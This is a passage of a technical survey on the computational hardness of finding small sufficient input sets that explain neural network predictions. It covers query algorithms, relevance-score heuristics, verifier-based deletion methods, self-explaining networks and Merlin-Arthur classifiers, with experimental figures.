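*The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) gives a randomised algorithm that finds a sufficient set of size k for any input with O(k⁸ log d) evaluations, if every input has a sufficient set of at most k members. The algorithm builds the set up instead of trimming it down as deletion does. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) reduces the number of evaluations to O(k log d) without randomness. For a million inputs and k = 10, this is about 200 evaluations, up to a constant factor, whereas deletion may need a million. The first paper also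 proves that no algorithm can improve on O(k log d) by more than a constant factor, even if it may return much larger sets.

Here k is the size needed for the worst input, not for the input being explained. In the classifier

x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND … AND x_d),

the input with x₁ = 0 and ones elsewhere needs d − 1 members, so k = d − 1. The algorithm may then return d − 1 members for the all-ones input as well, although x₁ alone is sufficient. Finding a set of the smallest size for a given input can take far more evaluations. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* proves that in the worst case nothing beats trying all sets of that size.

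### Which inputs should the average cover?

The distribution determines how to fill in the free inputs for a single prediction, and for an average it also determines which predictions count. The choice of distribution therefore matters more for an average, but both realistic data and random noise have serious drawbacks.

The faulty boat detector that Wäldchen and colleagues describe shows the problem with realistic data. In a simplified version, each image is two bits, one for a boat and one for water, and the detector outputs the water bit. If each bit equals 1 in half of the images and the two bits agree in 95 percent of images, fixing only the boat bit gives a score of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. At δ = 0.9, {boat} and {water} are therefore both smallest sets, and an algorithm may return {boat}, which hides the fault. If the bits were independent coin tosses, {boat} would score only 0.5 and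 {water} would score 1, so the fault would be visible.

Better models of the data don't remove this problem. Bassan and colleagues list alternatives to sampling directly from a dataset, including resampling from nearby data points and using generative models such as conditional diffusion models. The more accurately these methods reproduce the link between boats and water, the more easily the boat can substitute for the water.

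The usual argument for using realistic data is that the fill-ins are otherwise unrealistic, an objection that also applies to strict guarantees. If we fix the pixels of a boat and set the rest by coin toss, we get a boat-shaped patch surrounded by static, which is unlike any photograph in the training data.

This objection is even stronger for averages. With coin-toss inputs, nearly every x is itself an image of static, so a high average score is almost no evidence of a high score on photographs. The same applies to the guarantee by Blanc and colleagues. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if the algorithm fails on only one in a million of these, the failures could include every photograph anyone has ever taken. Blanc and colleagues name the restriction to binary inputs and the uniform distribution as the main limitation of their work.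 They believe it isn't necessary, but their analysis of the decision tree relies on it.

One compromise is to take x from real photographs and fill in the free pixels independently. The average then covers the predictions that users care about, and the boat detector's fault remains visible. But x and the fill-ins follow different distributions, so the score can fall when an input is added to the set. If there is only one photograph, the average is the score for a single prediction, so the worst-case theorem applies again.

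## Finding small sets in trained networks

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee small sets for every network, so practical methods give no such guarantee, can take exponential time, or change how the network is trained.

### Relevance scores instead of sets

After their hardness proof, Macdonald and colleagues proposed a heuristic called Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE). It replaces the yes/no choice for each input with a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and mixes the actual value xᵢ with random noise nᵢ:

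yᵢ = sᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · nᵢ.

A score of 1 keeps the input and a score of 0 replaces it with noise. RDE then looks for scores that minimise

D(s) + λ · (s₁ + … + s_d),

where D(s) is half the expected squared change in the network's output, and λ is a price on each unit of score. Scores can change gradually, so gradient descent can improve them step by step. It stops when small changes no longer help, which can happen far from the best solution.

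To compute D(s), RDE needs the mean and variance of the network's output. It approximates them by passing means and variances through the network one layer at a time, as if the values in each layer followed a Gaussian distribution. For a neuron whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after ReLU is

σ · f(μ/σ) + μ · F(μ/σ),

where f and F are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean is 0.40 and the variance 0.34. The true output is 0 half the time, so it is not Gaussian, but the method continues with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

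The simpler of two versions also ignores correlations between neurons. Suppose two such neurons always have the same output and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but this version gives it a variance of 0.68. The other version tracks the correlations approximately.

Macdonald and colleagues tested RDE on two networks. One was a small convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits with 99 percent accuracy. The other was VGG-16, a much larger network that reached 93.5 percent on the colour photographs of STL-10. They started from a random image, restored the original pixels in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the network's output returned to its original value. On MNIST, the output returned faster with RDE than with any of seven other methods. On STL-10, RDE was best while few pixels had been restored, but not at every later stage.

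These tests compare methods with one another rather than with the smallest set, which was unknown. In 2020 the same group therefore built a neural network that computes a Boolean function with known prime implicants and examined which relevance maps highlighted those implicants.

The classifier that looks for three zeros in a row shows how scores can mislead. On the input 00011000, positions 1 to 3 form a smallest sufficient set, and so do positions 6 to 8. Suppose we score each position by the probability that fixing it alone keeps the output at 1:

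| Positions | Fill-ins that keep the output at 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 75 of 128 |
| 2 and 7 | 67 of 128 |
| 1 and 8 | 60 of 128 |
| 4 and 5 | 37 of 128 |

The four highest scores belong to positions 3, 6, 2 and 7, which contain no complete run of zeros. Adding positions in order of score therefore takes five positions to guarantee the output, although three are enough. RDE can have the same problem. Macdonald and colleagues start it with a score of 0.2 at every position, and if the network treats both ends of the string alike, gradient descent always gives mirrored positions equal scores.

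Later versions changed the optimisation or the inputs. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) limits the total score in advance and minimises the distortion. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes CartoonX, which scores the parts of an image's wavelet decomposition instead of single pixels. This decomposition represents the image by details at several scales.

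### Are heuristic sets sufficient?

Other heuristics return sets directly. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, anchors and SIS (Sufficient Input Subsets), on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). A set passed if a verifier showed that no slight changes to the pixels outside it could alter the prediction. The sets from anchors passed in 25 percent of cases on MNIST, 3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 17 percent on GTSRB. For SIS, the figures were 22, 0 and 6 percent. Both methods rely on sampling and offer no strict guarantee, so this test is harder than the one they were designed for.

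*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* reports that 97.5 percent of anchors' sets on MNIST were sufficient, even though each pixel could change by up to 0.12 instead of 0.01. The networks and the test were also different. A set passed if an adversarial attack, which uses gradients to search for pixel values that change the prediction, found none. An attack can miss such values, while a verifier accepts a set only if it can prove that none exist. For the same network and range of changes, the true share of sufficient sets therefore lies between the share that a verifier proves sufficient and the share that an attack fails to refute.

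### Deleting inputs with a verifier

Most verifier-based methods use the one-at-a-time deletion procedure and ask the verifier, for each input in turn, whether freeing it could change the prediction.

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, illustrate a cheap way to answer many of these questions. Their example has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and two outputs:

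o₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
o₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

For x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class. If we free x₂, then x₁ + x₂ is between 0.9 and 1.2, and x₁ − x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.5. Adding and subtracting these ranges shows that o₁ is at least 1.1 and o₂ is at most 1.0. The network therefore still predicts the first class, and we can delete x₂ without calling an exact solver.

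If we free x₁ instead, o₁ ranges from 0.2 to 1.4 and o₂ from −0.3 to 0.9. (The paper gives smaller upper bounds but reaches the same conclusion.) These ranges overlap, so this method cannot determine whether x₁ can be freed, and we need an exact solver. The difference o₁ − o₂ equals 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 0.2), which is 0 whenever x₁ is at most 0.2. The outputs can therefore tie, so x₁ must stay fixed.

The exact solver uses a yes/no variable for whether each ReLU neuron is active. The ranges from the fast step also fix many of these variables, which reduces the solver's work. Gomes and colleagues tested this on networks with 3 to 8 layers of 3 to 16 neurons each, and let the free inputs take any value in their domain. For 20 MNIST images and a network with 6 layers of 8 neurons, the total time fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image.

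The solver ran for only 0.13 of those 2,513 seconds. Almost all the remaining time therefore went into computing ranges and rewriting constraints, although Gomes and colleagues describe this overhead as minimal. The overhead also explains why the new method was slower on some small networks. For an MNIST network with 4 layers of 8 neurons, the time rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds. Both methods return the same sets, and the paper doesn't report their sizes.

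### Smaller networks and larger batches

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* handles larger networks by verifying a simplified version first. It merges neurons that behave alike over the allowed range of inputs and replaces their effect with an interval that contains every value they could contribute. The simplified network outputs an interval for each class. If the interval for the predicted class lies entirely above the others, the input set being tested is sufficient for the original network too.

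If the intervals overlap, the algorithm looks for an input that breaks the guarantee in the simplified network and runs the original network on it. If the original network's prediction also changes, the deleted input has to go back into the set. Otherwise, the simplification may have caused the failure, so the algorithm restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 percent of the neurons and adds another 10 percent at each step.

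The MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network was the largest, with about 4.2 million weights. Pixels could change by at most 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB, and by 0.001 on CIFAR-10. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB. With a time limit, the new method also returned smaller sets:

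| Data | Pixels | Time limit | Average set, ordinary deletion | Average set, with merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

These differences come only from speed. Without a time limit, both methods delete the same inputs and end with the same set.

Freeing many inputs at once would save more time, but separate checks cannot justify it, because two inputs may be harmless alone and change the prediction together. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this with linear bounds on the network's output. Each rival class has a budget, which is the amount its score can rise before it might win, and freeing an input uses up part of every budget. Suppose the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20, and three inputs have these costs:

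| Input | Cost for rival class 1 | Cost for rival class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 8 |
| second | 7 | 4 |
| third | 3 | 3 |

We can free any two of these inputs, but not all three, because their total for the first rival class would be 12, which exceeds its budget of 10. Choosing the largest group that fits every class's budget is a knapsack problem and is NP-hard when there are several rival classes, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It then recomputes the bounds with the chosen inputs free and repeats the process.

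Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier method that searches for batches of deletable inputs with an exact verifier. The networks were small: the fully connected ones had two hidden layers of ten neurons. Pixels could change by 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB. The table gives average set sizes and times:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
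| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME usually found smaller sets, except for the fully connected GTSRB network. The first and last columns both contain irreducible sets, so irreducible sets in trained networks can be clearly larger than necessary. For the convolutional MNIST network, the smallest sets have at most 114 inputs on average, and the sets from VeriX+ alone averaged about 40 percent more than that.

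Verifiers can also save time by reusing information from earlier queries. This is possible because, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) points out, the queries in such a search all concern the same network and input, and differ only in which parts of that input are fixed.

### Bounding the factor for one prediction

A verifier can also show that a particular set is close to the smallest in size. If changing one input alone can flip the prediction, every sufficient set must contain that input. Suppose 12 inputs can each flip the prediction alone, and deletion has found a sufficient set of 20. The smallest set has at least 12 inputs, so the set of 20 is at most 20/12 (about 1.67) times as large as the smallest.

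Groups of inputs can improve this bound. If two inputs can flip the prediction together, every sufficient set must contain at least one of them. Three such pairs that share no members with each other or with the 12 single inputs raise the lower bound to 15 and reduce the factor to 1.33. The bound becomes exact when it accounts for every group that can flip the prediction, because the smallest sufficient set is the smallest set that contains a member of every such group.

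Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, turned this idea into an algorithm that runs two searches in parallel. One deletes inputs to find a small sufficient set, and the other looks for single inputs and pairs that can flip the prediction. Queries about one or two free inputs are usually fast, but the number of groups to check grows quickly with group size. An image with 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs and 80 million groups of three.

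The tests of the algorithm used networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. After one hour per image, the set found was on average 1.61 times as large as the lower bound on MNIST and 1.19 times as large on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images of the same size. Both factors are far below 784, which is all that the trivial answer of keeping every pixel guarantees.

Flipping pairs can share members, so the lower bound requires the smallest set that contains a member of every pair. Bassan and Katz approximated this set with a greedy algorithm that may return up to twice as many inputs as necessary. A valid lower bound must therefore use half of the greedy result, but the paper's formula doesn't include this correction, so it is unclear whether they applied it. If they didn't, the true guarantees could be weaker by up to a factor of two, and the average ratios would still be at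 most 3.22 and 2.38.

The choice of images also favours small ratios. Bassan and Katz used the 100 images on which each network was least confident. When two classes are nearly tied, changing any one of many pixels can flip the prediction, which raises the lower bound. When the network is confident, or pixels are allowed to change only slightly, there may be no single pixel or pair of pixels that can flip the prediction. The lower bound then gives no information, even if the set found is the smallest.

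The hard instances for sufficient sets have this property. In the short proof for δ = 1, each variable of a formula is the XOR of many inputs, all of which are 0. Flipping the prediction requires changing at least one input for every variable that a satisfying assignment sets to 1. If every satisfying assignment sets at least 50 variables to 1, no group of fewer than 50 inputs can flip the prediction, so a search through single inputs and pairs finds nothing.

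### Models whose smallest sets are known

For neural additive models, which add up the outputs of one small network per input, one can measure the actual factor instead of bounding it. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, computed smallest sufficient sets for models trained on three tables of medical and financial data. They also ran the deletion procedure on the same models, once in a fixed order and once starting with the inputs to which the prediction was least sensitive. The average sizes were:

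| Data | Smallest set | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 |

Deleting inputs in a good order was almost optimal on the credit data but hardly helped on the breast cancer data, where the sets remained four times as large as necessary. A trained model's irreducible sets can therefore be much larger than its smallest ones, even when the model has no interactions between inputs.

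The same experiments show why proofs matter. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the search finished in 5 to 7 seconds instead of minutes, but a verifier could confirm only 31 percent of the resulting sets on the credit data and 25 percent on FICO HELOC.

### Why verifiers leave the theorem intact

These results are consistent with the hardness theorems, because the theorems concern polynomial-time algorithms and a verifier can take exponential time. An exact verifier may have to consider every combination of active and inactive neurons, and 48 ReLU neurons have about 280 trillion combinations.

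In practice, bounds rule out most combinations. In the largest MNIST test by Gomes and colleagues, the bounds settled 59 percent of the yes/no variables. In a network with 48 neurons, that would leave about 20 variables undecided, or about a million combinations. But no theorem guarantees a similar reduction for other networks, and when a network encodes a logical formula, the verifier has to solve SAT.

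The complexity of the strict case shows that smallest sufficient sets would be hard to find even with a perfect verifier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* describes this search in standard networks as infeasible even for toy examples, since it can require exponentially many verifier calls. It adds that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so the measured set sizes and bounds all come from small networks.

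### Networks that output their own sets

One can train a network to make small sets easy to find, instead of explaining it after training. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues train networks to output both a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every input. The inputs that score at least 0.5 form the set.

Each training step runs the network twice, first on the original input and then on a version that keeps only the inputs in the set and changes the others. The training loss has three terms. One penalises wrong predictions, another penalises a different prediction in the second run, and the last is the sum of the scores, which favours small sets.

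For images, an adversarial attack chose the changed values during training and again during testing. The results were:

| Data | Network | Share of inputs in the set | Sets that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | feed-forward | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

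On MNIST, this is about 11 of 784 pixels. The network outputs the set with its prediction in less than a millisecond, while SIS needed more than four minutes per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Bassan and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. Its sets contained 29 to 54 percent of the text, and more than 95 percent of them preserved the prediction. Accuracy fell by less than one point.

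All these figures are measurements, and the training method guarantees neither that a set is sufficient nor that it is close to the smallest. Almost one in five ImageNet sets failed the attack, and a stronger attack might defeat more. On CIFAR-10, SIS found much smaller sets, with 0.9 percent of the inputs, but only 85 percent of those sets withstood the attack.

Training also costs about twice as much computation, and more when it includes attacks.

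Another risk of joint training is that the network could learn to encode its prediction in its choice of set. Suppose the second run turns all pixels outside the set black. The network might then keep one pixel in the top row for every cat and one in the bottom row for every dog. The position of the remaining pixel would be enough to reproduce the prediction, but the user would learn nothing about cats or dogs from it.

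### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), which Wäldchen co-wrote, describes a way to prevent such codes by adding an opponent. A classifier called Arthur receives only a small part of each image and either outputs a class or abstains. One algorithm, Merlin, selects a part to lead Arthur to the correct class, while another, Morgana, selects a part to lead it to a wrong one. The pixel code would fail because Morgana could show Arthur a pixel from the top row of a dog image.

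A simple calculation shows what low error rates would guarantee. Suppose there are two equally common classes, boats and other images. Let ε_c be the share of boats that Arthur fails to recognise with Merlin's help, and ε_s the share of other images for which Morgana can make Arthur answer "boat". At least 1 − ε_c of the boats contain some part that leads to the answer "boat", and at most ε_s of the other images do. An image that contains such a part is therefore a boat with probability at least

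(1 − ε_c) / (1 − ε_c + ε_s).

If both error rates are 5 percent, this is 0.95.

The bound applies to all convincing parts taken together, and a single part can be much less informative. For example, 100 boat images might each have their own distinctive detail, while one of 100 other images contains all 100 details. Merlin can show Arthur each boat's detail, and Arthur recognises every boat. Morgana fools Arthur on only one of the other 100 images, so ε_s is 1 percent. But each detail occurs in exactly one boat image and one other image, so it gives no information about the class.

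The paper calls this problem asymmetric feature correlation. It argues that training is unlikely to exploit such correlations, because Merlin and Arthur must learn a strategy that also works on new images. It also conjectures that if the correlation in a dataset is hard to compute, it is hard to exploit, which would mean that computational hardness protects the user.

The guarantee also depends on how well Morgana finds misleading parts. In practice, Morgana is an algorithm that can overlook one, so the measured ε_s may be lower than the true value. The loss in accuracy is ε_c, the share of images that Arthur can no longer classify correctly from a small part. The guarantee concerns how well a part indicates the class in the data, so it does not cover the smallest relevant set of an existing network.

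### Do the hard instances matter for trained networks?

The theorem may have little bearing on trained networks. Macdonald and colleagues concluded in 2019 that worst-case hardness "justifies the use of heuristic explanation methods in practical applications". Bassan and colleagues likewise note in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that their hardness results do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics. The measured ratios of 1.61 and 1.19 support this view, even if the true ratios are twice as large, but they come from tiny networks and from images chosen for their low confidence.

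On the opposing reading, nobody has proved that any typical property of trained networks excludes the hard instances. Having few layers, small weights or high accuracy does not exclude them. For example, suppose an accurate classifier for black-and-white images in which one corner pixel is always black is given a new class. The modified network outputs this class only if the corner pixel is white and the hard classifier Φ from the main theorem's proof outputs 1 on the other pixels. Otherwise, its prediction is unchanged.

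The new network agrees with the original on every real image, so no test on real images can distinguish them. But the all-white image belongs to the new class, and its smallest relevant set is as hard to approximate as before. If the formula is satisfiable, there is a relevant set with at most k′ + 1 pixels, including the corner; otherwise, every relevant set has more than m′ pixels.

Supporters of the first reading can reply that nobody needs an explanation for an all-white image, and that training would not produce such a network. That is reasonable for a company explaining its own model's predictions on ordinary data, but less reassuring for an auditor, because a developer with something to hide could deliberately build hard cases into the network it submits.

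Neither reading has been proved for ordinary images and honestly trained networks. The guarantees for most inputs do not settle the question, because they apply to random bit strings, not photographs. A proof would need a property that trained networks have and that makes small sets easy to find. Neural additive models have such a property by design, but only because they exclude the interactions between inputs that standard networks can learn.
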